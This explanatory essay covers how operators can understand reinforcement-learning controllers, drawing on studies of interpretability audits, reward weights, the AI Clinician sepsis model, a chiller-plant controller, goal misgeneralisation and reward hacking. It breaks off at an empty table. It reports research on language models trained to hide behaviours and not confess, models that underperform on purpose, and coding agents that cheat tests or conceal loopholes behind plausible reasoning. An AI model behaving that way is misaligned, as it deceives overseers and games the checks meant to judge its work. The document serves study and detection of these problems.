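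The result doesn't show how much examining the internals contributed, because one technique used in that research requires no access to activations. In this technique, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide. In another game that year, however, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming in tests.

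Games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the secret can't search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% using only prompting, with a second model writing many varied openings for the target model to continue.

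Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. In one case, a sparse autoencoder revealed patterns related to AI regulation, and the agent then found a hidden bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. Two of the prompting tools led the agent to the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

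The models in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) are closer to a control system, because they base their decisions on named quantities. The researchers trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. Each case had ten fields, such as a risk estimate or whether logging was on, but the tree used only one to four of them. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

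When the models gave no explanation of their decisions, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without a tool. The best tool, which estimates how much each field influences the answer, raised its accuracy to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing made no reliable difference. Zhong and colleagues found that the successful tools' output depended on whether a field affected the decision, while the output of most other tools depended mainly on which field it was. When the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool.

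The successful tools work on the same principle as some saliency maps, so the failures in Breakout and Amidar do not rule out all measures of influence. A field called "risk estimate" has a clear meaning, unlike a bright patch near a tunnel, and BCOOLER's readings are also named. However, Zhong and colleagues gave the agent ten cases chosen at random, while BCOOLER's engineers could query the network about any case they liked. They might learn as much by changing one reading at a time as they would from the tool.

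How much internal tools help also depends on what is hidden. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three internal tools helped an AI auditor uncover racial biases planted in models for clinical use, but one of them made age biases harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that because researchers plant such behaviours with narrow extra training, it is unclear whether tools that find them would also find behaviours that arise naturally. A controller that has learned the wrong goal by accident would be an example of naturally arising behaviour.

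### Cost, completeness and who does the inspecting

Sceptics doubt that examining a network is worth the effort. For a language model with nine billion parameters, just training the helper networks used in one form of circuit tracing can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. BCOOLER's networks are about ten thousand times smaller, so skilled people's time would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect 96 channels by hand for one game. BCOOLER is retrained daily, so such an analysis would be out of date before anyone finished it.

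An inspection can also create false confidence. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no sign of deception and declares the model safe, although the deception could be in the other 70%. They want every report to state how much the researchers examined and with which tools. The amount is hard to state because nobody has a standard way to measure the share of a network's computation that an explanation covers.

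Examining networks' internals has brought few practical benefits so far. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that few findings have led to better performance. Engineers who find the part of a network responsible for a behaviour may still be unable to change that behaviour reliably. Barez and colleagues, who work in the field, say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

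Operators would struggle to use this kind of information anyway. BCOOLER issues new settings every five minutes, and nobody could study activations in that time. Even a dedicated investigator can miss a behaviour despite useful evidence. One model in *AuditBench* cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found patterns related to the format of programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the AI agent investigating the model kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and failed to identify the cheating.

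Supporters can reply that specialists, rather than operators, could inspect a network before it goes into service and explain their findings in plain terms. If they found that BCOOLER's predictions relied on the chiller's thermometer, they could tell operators to switch the controller off after any recalibration until the networks had adapted. Operators could follow that instruction without understanding activations. The specialists would not need a complete account of the network to give this warning, and engineers could confirm that the predictions relied on the thermometer by changing its reading and watching the prediction.

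Specialists could also leave an automatic monitor in place, such as a probe that raises an alarm when it detects a known warning sign. Barez and colleagues warn that such monitors can stop working without any visible error when conditions change, so they recommend combining them with checks on behaviour. Language models may eventually do part of the inspection, although in one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, tools for examining internals gave AI investigators no clear advantage.

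Daily retraining complicates this division of labour. The plant could keep the same networks between inspections, but they would then stop learning from new data, and that learning may be why BCOOLER's savings grew during its tests. Alternatively, the specialists could automate their most useful checks and run them on every new set of networks. This would catch known faults if they returned, but a new kind of fault could go unnoticed until the next full inspection.

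## What reward weights tell an operator about priorities

Examining a network takes specialists, but anyone can read a list of reward weights, because people chose them. An operator who sees weights of 100 and 1 on two parts of the reward will naturally, but often wrongly, conclude that the system puts the first part far ahead of the second.

Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums,

$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n ,$$

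where each $x$ is a measured quantity, such as energy use, and each $w$ is its reward weight. One unit of $x_1$ is worth $w_1/w_2$ units of $x_2$. This ratio is the trade-off rate. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves all the rates unchanged, so a single weight means nothing by itself.

### Units and frequency

Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per collision. If it crashes once every $d$ kilometres, its net score over that distance is $d - 100$ points, while a parked car earns nothing. Driving therefore scores higher than parking whenever crashes are more than 100 km apart. A car that drove 50 km a day could crash every two days and still break even, although the penalty for a crash is 100 times the reward for a kilometre. To require 500,000 km between crashes, the designers would have to set the penalty at 500,000 points.

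A weight also depends on the unit of measurement. A penalty of 5 points per degree Fahrenheit above a limit is the same as 9 points per degree Celsius. How often a penalty applies matters too. A penalty of 1 point at every five-minute step adds up to 288 points a day, which outweighs a penalty of 200 points applied once a day.

Weights can be misleading even when the scores share a scale. The power-grid competition weights operation at 0.8 and low-carbon performance at 0.2. If two controllers differ by 0.01 on operation and 0.2 on low-carbon performance, the weighted differences are 0.008 and 0.04, so low-carbon performance decides which controller wins despite its smaller weight.

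### Published rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of arithmetic to published research. They reviewed 19 papers, studied ten closely, and could calculate the necessary totals for nine. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher total.

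They then looked for each reward's *indifference point*. This is the probability $p$ of arriving safely at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a trip. In the example above, a 10 km trip earns 10 points if the car arrives and −95 if it crashes halfway. The two sides are equal when $p = 95/105$, so the reward accepts a chance of crashing of almost one in ten on every trip.

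Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into kilometres per crash and compared it with accident statistics. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for such a driver would be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

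The designers could reply that, under a realistic penalty, a system early in its training would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its intended value as the driving improves. An operator would then need to know which value applied at the end of training.

Their other checks show more ways to misread a list of weights. If the designers leave out passenger comfort, the reward has no penalty for any amount of hard braking, even to save one second. If they penalise both collisions and repair costs, damage to the car counts twice, and neither weight shows the full penalty. Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward, the discount, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a trip. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the researchers.

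### Discounts and fixed windows

The discount factor $\gamma$ changes trade-off rates over time. A cost that arrives $k$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^k$ of its stated weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, a cost one hour ahead still counts for 89%. Twenty-four hours is 288 steps, and

$$0.99^{288} \approx 0.055 ,$$

so a cost at this time tomorrow counts for about 5.5%. The system would accept a cost of 100 points tomorrow to save 6 points now.

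Small changes in the discount factor $\gamma$ or the step length can greatly change how much future costs count. With five-minute steps and $\gamma$ at 0.999, a cost one day away keeps 75% of its weight. With one-minute steps and $\gamma$ at 0.99, it keeps less than a millionth. An operator who sees the reward weights but not the discount factor and step length can't work out how the system weighs today's costs against tomorrow's.

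BCOOLER avoids the problem by using a fixed 15-minute window, which facility managers found easier to understand than discounting. Luo and colleagues also chose it because they needed to predict the highest and lowest sensor readings in a period, which is awkward with the usual way of learning discounted totals. They cite research in which fixed windows did no worse than discounting, even when rewards were rare or delayed.

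The time window suits settings such as water flow, which responds within about five minutes, but not the number of chillers running, which hand-written rules set. The engineers did not let the controller set the order in which chillers take turns, because the plant can change that order only every few weeks. Facility managers could understand the time window, but the learned part of the system controlled less of the plant.

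### When a weighted sum skips the compromise

Suppose a building can run under three policies, which score as follows on comfort and energy saving:

| Policy | Comfort | Saving | Total with weights $w$ and $1-w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort first | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| Saving first | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For any value of $w$, at least one of the first two totals is 5 or more, so no choice of weights will select the compromise. The system prioritizes comfort at $w = 0.51$ and saving at $w = 0.49$. An operator who saw weights of 51% and 49% would expect a balanced policy, but the selected policy scores zero on one of the goals.

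All three policies are on the *Pareto front*, the set of policies for which any gain on one goal requires a loss on another. On a graph of the two scores, the compromise lies below the straight line between the other two policies, where a weighted sum never selects a point. If the compromise scored (6, 6), equal weights would select it.

Alternating daily between the two extremes would average (5, 5), which beats the compromise's (4, 4) on both goals. That would be better for the energy bill, which adds up over the month, but it would leave the occupants uncomfortable every second day. Whether the compromise is better depends on whether people care about the average or about each day, and the weights don't show which.

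Knox and colleagues give a similar example from driving. A reward based on the share of the route covered gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer the second.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the goals separate for longer. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) describes its reward as a vector with one number for each objective. Many of these methods learn a set of policies and leave the choice among them until later, so a car's owner could change the weight on fuel when its price changes. But if someone makes that choice with a weighted sum, another policy will again rank above the (4, 4) policy. GridOptions avoids this by showing operators the plans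 with their separate results.

AIhub's *Extending the reward structure in reinforcement learning* (2026), an interview with the doctoral researcher Tanmay Ambadkar, describes policies that adapt when a user changes their preferences among the goals. Ambadkar is also studying non-linear ways to combine the goals, which could favour a compromise. Policies are harder to train with these combinations because standard methods assume that the value of a plan is the reward for the next step plus the value of everything after it.

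### Shaping terms

Some weights in a reward may have nothing to do with priorities, because they belong to shaping terms, the extra rewards that speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which of these terms are harmless. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

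$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The best policy stays the same whatever potential the designers choose. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a long run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which is the same for every policy. If the run ends, the final state needs a potential of zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added term can change the best policy, unless the designers know more about how the task works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this to the full set of reward changes that keep the same best policies.

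Suppose the designers of a chiller controller set the potential at −2 points for each degree above 45°F, and take $\gamma$ as 1 for simplicity. Cooling the water from 48°F to 46°F then earns 4 points, and letting it warm again loses 4. This shaping term has no effect on what the best policy would do, but an operator who saw "2 points per °F" next to "1 point per kilowatt-hour" might wrongly conclude that the system would use two kilowatt-hours to cool the water by one degree.

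If the designers reward cooling but forget to penalize warming, the term is no longer harmless, because the system can repeatedly earn 4 points by letting the water warm up and then cooling it. Knox and colleagues describe the same loophole in an agent that moves in circles to collect rewards for progress and never reaches its goal.

Shaping without the guarantee is common. Knox and colleagues found shaping terms in 13 of the 19 driving papers, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight papers with shaping terms that they studied closely listed these terms separately from the real goals. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robotics work also relies on shaping terms that can change the best policy.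 An operator therefore needs to know which terms are training aids and whether they meet Ng and colleagues' condition.

### Studies of people who set rewards

If weights were easy to interpret, experts should be able to choose them correctly. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* with 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. An agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It had to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

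Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy for the rewards in this table is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent keeps collecting 0.3 there, while a trip to the food risks many steps at −1. The participant gave the best state the highest number and the worst state the lowest, but judged each state separately and overlooked how the rewards add up. Booth and colleagues heard this kind of reasoning from 83% of participants, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. An operator who reads a list of weights this way would make the same mistake.

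The layout also mattered, with 83% of the rewards working when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and 47% when they were in opposite corners. The same four numbers could produce the intended behaviour in one layout but not in another. A chiller plant also changes with the season and the condition of its equipment, so its operators can't assume that the same weights will keep producing the same behaviour.

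Booth and colleagues also trained agents with 5,196 different rewards under several discount factors ($\gamma$). How well a reward did with $\gamma = 0.99$ was almost unrelated to how well it did with $\gamma = 0.8$. One reward kept the agent fed for about 94,000 training steps with $\gamma = 0.8$, but only about 13,000 with $\gamma = 0.99$. These totals cover all of training, so they partly reflect how fast the agent learned.

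More weights make the job harder. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Participants watched 15 pairs of landings, knew which landing in each pair an expert preferred, and saw the total reward that their weights gave to each. Six of them also saw an agreement score. Without ties, this score is

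$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward ranks as the expert does and $Q$ is the number it ranks the other way. With 12 pairs right and 3 wrong, it is 0.6.

Agents trained on rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the group without it. With so few participants, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Both groups found the work laborious, averaging 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it. An earlier study of 11 people, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), found that the same kind of score also helped people choose between finished rewards.

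People set reward weights better when they can consider one environment at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), online participants used sliders to set weights for one of two tasks. Thirty participants worked on a route through a grid, and 60 worked on a robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. In the usual method, participants looked for one set of weights that worked in every environment, and a change that corrected the behavior in one environment often made it wrong in another. In the alternative, they set separate weights for each environment, and a program then estimated the overall reward that would best explain all their choices.

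The alternative took 51% less time on average, and in new environments the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was 70% smaller. Participants had an easier job than real designers because the researchers showed them the desired path. The program treated the slider settings as evidence of what people wanted in a particular environment. An operator can sensibly read weights chosen during last summer's tests the same way, as evidence of what somebody wanted in those tests.

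Luo and colleagues, who developed BCOOLER, also found it very hard to get facility managers to name penalties for breaking comfort limits, although the managers could easily judge whether a particular situation broke one. The developers therefore used constraints. A constraint is easier to state than a weight, but it sets an extreme trade-off rate, because no energy saving can make up for a predicted breach and keeping the water well inside the limit earns no extra reward.

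### Derived and learned rewards

Designers can also calculate suitable weights instead of guessing them. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) presents an "interpretable" reward with four parts: reaching the required final state, guidance along the way, a penalty for breaking limits, and lower cost. The method derives bounds on the four weights that are meant to keep the system within its constraints. For example, if a controller can never save more than 50 points in a run, a penalty above 50 outweighs anything it could save by breaking a limit. In simulation, rewards with weights inside the bounds did better than randomly weighted ones. An operator could check whether the weights in use are still within the bounds.

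Other recent work does not use readable weights. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that hand-written rewards for intensive care are highly sensitive to design choices. They used a language model to score 25,370 intensive-care stays based on their discharge summaries. Scores ranged from 1, for a patient who died after a rapid and possibly preventable decline, to 5, for a good recovery. They then trained a neural network to give higher total rewards to stays with better scores.

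On past records, the treatment policies trained with this reward were associated with more days without organ support and faster recovery from shock. Mortality was about the same as with simpler rewards based on outcomes. The five-point scale is easy to read and covers more than survival. But in this system the reward is as opaque as the policy, because a doctor can't see how the network turns a blood pressure reading into reward points.

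### What to display instead

An operator would learn more from a trade-off rate in familiar units than from the raw weights. For the self-driving car, the screen could show that driving earns more reward than not driving whenever crashes are more than 100 km apart. For a chiller plant, it could show how many kilowatt-hours the system would use to keep the water one degree cooler for an hour, and how much a penalty counts if it comes tomorrow.

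Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, so that designers no longer need weights between different units. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death when it compared safety measures in 2020. Money would suit power grids well, since redispatch already has a price. People would disagree about the price of a blackout or a patient's discomfort, but they could at least see the figure in dispute.

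A screen should also show the options the system rejected. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) tested explanations that compare a planning program's choice with other options on the Pareto front and describe the results of each in terms users know. In a user study, these explanations helped people better understand the trade-offs and judge whether a decision was appropriate. In the building example, an operator would see (4, 4) on the list and could ask for it, even though no setting of the weights would produce it.

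Operators also benefit from knowing how firmly the weights support a recommendation. In the earlier grid example, line switching beat redispatch by one point overall, despite doing 3 points worse on overload. If overload counted for a third more, that 3-point disadvantage would grow to 4 and the two options would tie. Above that threshold, the system would recommend redispatch. Operators can use this threshold more easily than the weight itself, but it is approximate because a system with a different weight might also act differently later on.

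Operators may also interpret the name of a reward feature in different ways. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people were told the name of a feature the robot had not learned well enough, then taught the robot by demonstration. Their interpretations of the name differed, and their demonstrations conflicted. The researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour. A control room could similarly use past events, showing operators two days from the plant's records with the total reward for each. If the operators prefer the day with the lower total, the reward does not match their priorities.

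## Whether the trained system pursues the objective on display

Even when a reward matches the operators' priorities and they read it correctly, the trained system may not behave as the reward implies. It may predict the effects of its actions poorly because its data were limited. It may have learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Or it may have found a way to collect reward without achieving what its designers wanted.

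These causes have different signs. A system with poor estimates predicts more reward than it gets. In new conditions, a system with the wrong goal acts competently but earns little reward. A system that exploits a loophole earns a high measured reward but produces poor real results.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid to give and when to start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In 2018 a team led by Matthieu Komorowski published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of both. Its reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no shaping terms and no weights that an operator could misread.

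The team used about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital. They summarised each patient every four hours and grouped similar summaries into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of two treatments gave 25 possible actions. A program counted how often each action in each state had led to every other state, then calculated which action had the highest expected reward in each state. The resulting policy is a table of 750 recommendations, with no neural network.

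Trying the policy on patients would have been dangerous, so the team estimated its value from past cases. Their method, importance sampling, multiplies each patient's outcome by a factor

$$\rho = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability of choosing the treatment $a_t$ that the patient actually received in state $s_t$. Patients whose treatment resembled the recommendations count for more. For this calculation, the team assumed that the AI policy takes its recommended action 99% of the time. If the other 24 actions share the remaining 1% equally, a single mismatch makes a patient count about 2,400 times less than a match would. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the few patients whose doctors happened to do nearly everything the policy recommends.

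On records from 128 other intensive-care units, the AI policy scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9, on a scale from −100 to +100. The policy would have given vasopressors more often than the doctors did (30% of the time versus 17%) and less fluid on average. Mortality was lowest among patients who had received close to the doses it recommended. *Precision medicine in sepsis* points out that this association does not show that following the system improves outcomes. Doctors may have given unusual doses because those patients were already sicker.

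### The critique and the reply

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed an odd result in the original publication. In most of the original team's 500 versions of the model, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues blamed the evaluation method. If a very sick patient dies even though the doctors did everything right, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the score of a policy that would have done something different.

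They also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of 15 hours while their version recommended no treatment. They suggested that a reward based only on survival had kept it from learning how the drugs relate to blood pressure. Four-hour summaries could also hide this relationship, because if a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four hours, the summary can show a normal pressure and a dose of the drug.

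In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that a different model's treatment of one hand-picked patient is not evidence about their own model. They agreed that the estimate for the no-treatment policy counts only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI policy benefits in the same way, since the AI policy gives vasopressors more often than doctors do. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of past decisions matched the AI's recommendation. When they simulated patients under the doctors' policy, mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the average stay was 14.5 steps, compared with 14.4. They defended the 90-day reward by arguing that treatments can improve short-term readings and still reduce survival. They called the system a proof of concept that needed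 trials before clinical use.

The reply is convincing about the single patient. But the conceded point weakens the main result by showing that the method can rank a policy above doctors merely because of which patients it counts.

### What simulated patients revealed

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) used the original team's code in *Trajectory Inspection*, which avoided the objection about a different model. They used the learned model to simulate what would happen to real patients under its recommendations, then compared the simulations with the medical records.

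One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. The most common treatment in her state was 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial vasopressor dose. Doctors had chosen that treatment only 6 of the 632 times the state occurred, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 who received the common treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. The program ranked the rare treatment higher because its observed survival rate was 100%. However, if the true chance of survival were 92% under both treatments, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time ($0.92^6 \approx 0.6$).

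The original team had excluded actions seen fewer than five times in a state, so six cases were enough to keep an action. Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states where doctors had most rarely taken the action the policy recommended. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87 of them.

The model also predicted that patients would leave intensive care implausibly early, sometimes within four hours of a large vasopressor dose. A shortcut in preparing the data caused this. Each patient's record covered at most 20 four-hour steps, and if the patient was still in intensive care at the end, the program added a jump straight to "survived" or "died". The model's states don't include how long a patient has been in intensive care, so it allowed these jumps throughout the stay instead of only at the last step. Of the simulated stays in which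 the patient survived to discharge, 52.8% ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% in the records.

Komorowski and colleagues missed the excess of very short stays because their check compared averages, and the average stay was about right.

In a second case, all five simulations predicted survival for a man who died after doctors found advanced lung cancer. The model had no information about the cancer, and neither fluids nor vasopressors treat it.

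The AI Clinician pursued its stated objective, in the sense that its recommendations maximised expected survival in its model of patients. The faults were in that model, so an operator could have read the reward and all 750 recommendations without finding them.

### What patient records can support

More recent work suggests that better programming would solve only part of the problem. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) studied ICU-Sepsis, a public test-bed built from the same hospital's records. It has 713 states and 25 actions, but only about one in eight state-action combinations occurs often enough to estimate what follows. The rest must be filled in by assumption. The default assumption is that a rare treatment works like the average of the common ones. Under this assumption, 78% of patients survive when treatments are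 picked at random, about the same as under the doctors' policy. If every rare treatment is instead assumed to kill the patient, survival is 1% with random choice and 42% under the doctors' policy.

Alif and colleagues accept that one policy beats another only if its worst case is better than the other's best case. Where rare treatments affected the comparison, 6.6% of pairs passed. They could not show that any of the 19 policies they examined beat either the doctors or random choice. This standard is very strict, since nobody thinks every rare treatment is fatal. Assuming that rare treatments have no hidden benefit raised the share of pairs that passed to 46.3%, but the records cannot confirm that assumption.

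Regrouping data into regular time intervals can be just as misleading. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained insulin policies on data from 30 simulated diabetes patients. Policies trained on four-hour summaries did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and evaluations on summarised data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Predictions based on the original timings were reasonably accurate. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had regrouped their data into regular intervals and only three had tested a policy on patients in a prospective trial.

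*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) notes that even the treatment records may be wrong, because staff enter doses late or make mistakes. Some researchers now make more modest claims about their results. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* presents its policy as a source of hypotheses rather than a rule about which treatment works.

Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, tested whether patient records contain enough information about the effects of treatment. They trained 81 models to predict how severe a patient's sepsis would become. Adding the doses the patient received to a model's inputs barely improved its predictions. Doctors may vary their doses too little to produce a measurable effect, or unrecorded facts about the patient may matter more. The models may also have failed to learn how to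 use the doses.

### The chiller network that ignored its settings

BCOOLER's engineers saw the same symptom in a chiller plant, where they could do more about it. An early network ignored the action settings, but this was hard to detect because its error scores looked good.

Most of the network's training data came from the plant's hand-written rules, which always respond to the same conditions in the same way. Suppose the rules run one chiller when demand is below 500 tons of cooling and two when it is above. Demand then determines the number of chillers, so a network that receives the demand can predict energy use accurately without using the chiller setting. But a network that relies on this shortcut can't compare the energy use of one chiller with that of two at the same demand.

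Luo and colleagues exposed the fault with sensitivity tests. Each test takes the readings from one moment, changes a single setting and compares the change in the network's prediction with the change that experts expect. For example, the plant's records showed that two chillers use more power than one at a demand of about 200 tons, but less at 800. The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the tests into one score:

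$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \frac{|\Delta_{\text{predicted}} - \Delta_{\text{expected}}|}{\text{typical size of the effect}} .$$

If a change should add 20 kilowatts, which is also the typical size, and the network predicts no increase, the error is 1. A perfect prediction has an error of 0. This error became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new network.

To improve the network, the engineers reduced its inputs to the most useful readings and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs and layers. They accepted that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The network still hadn't learned how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use, so they discarded the data collected while hand-written rules ran the system and trained only on data from BCOOLER's operation. That left about a tenth as much data, but BCOOLER's experiments had varied the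 settings enough to separate their effects from those of the weather.

Sensitivity tests can only check relationships that somebody has thought of, and their value depends on how good the experts' expectations are. Intensive-care researchers could run similar tests, but they could not copy the change of training data, because experimenting with a vasopressor could kill someone, while experimenting with a pump only uses a little electricity.

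### Learning a different goal

A system can learn to pursue something other than the objective on display, and more accurate predictions would not help with that. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a platform game where an agent dodges enemies to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end.

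The reward was correct throughout. In training, "go to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward as "get the coin" and was apparently easier to learn. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Success rates can mislead because an agent may reach the displayed objective without pursuing it. In a replication with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent heading right often hits the coin by accident. The small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

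More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere. Designers can add this variety only if they know which two things always occur together in training.

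The wrong goal an agent learns can also be a useful step towards the right one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. A plant controller trained during a shortage of cooling capacity might similarly keep building up reserves after the shortage had ended.

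Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in the goals that agents learn. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on two goals in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often for about 90% of the pairs that were not used to calculate the scores.

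Preferences learned in the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. An operator could therefore change the active objective, see the new one on the screen and still have a system that partly pursues the old one. This risk applies to networks that choose actions directly and that engineers retrain rather than train from scratch. It applies much less to BCOOLER's explicit ranking.

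It is still hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Shape influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Loopholes in the reward

Reward hacking differs from goal misgeneralisation because the system does earn a high reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping forms, one in which the reward is flawed and another in which the reward is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the system skip the task.

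A missing meter could give a chiller plant's controller a flawed reward. BCOOLER saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder, which made the chillers more efficient and lowered the plant's total consumption. If the meter had left out the towers, the reward would have favoured running them harder still, beyond the point where the plant as a whole saved energy. The screen would show "minimise energy" and a falling energy figure while the electricity bill rose.

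*Maco-RL* (2026) reports the second form in agents that write software, which earned reward by finding existing solutions instead of writing their own. In one task, an agent had to repair Django, a widely used web framework. It searched the project's stored history, found the fix programmers had already made and applied it. Other agents copied working code from leftover build files or from a duplicate folder. The developers removed these copies and protected the files used to check answers.

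The developers found these shortcuts in records of the agents' actions. A system's own explanation may be less reliable. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes models that exploit a loophole while giving plausible reasoning that conceals it. It proposes looking for signs of this in gradients, the numbers that training uses to adjust the network weights.

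A simpler precaution is to measure the real result separately from the reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises. At a chiller plant, for example, operators could compare the controller's energy figure with the reading on the utility's meter. The "oversight metrics" in a Reward Report serve the same purpose.

### Which checks could have revealed the gaps

| Gap | Surface-level transparency | Behavioural tests | Internal study |
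|---|---|---|---|
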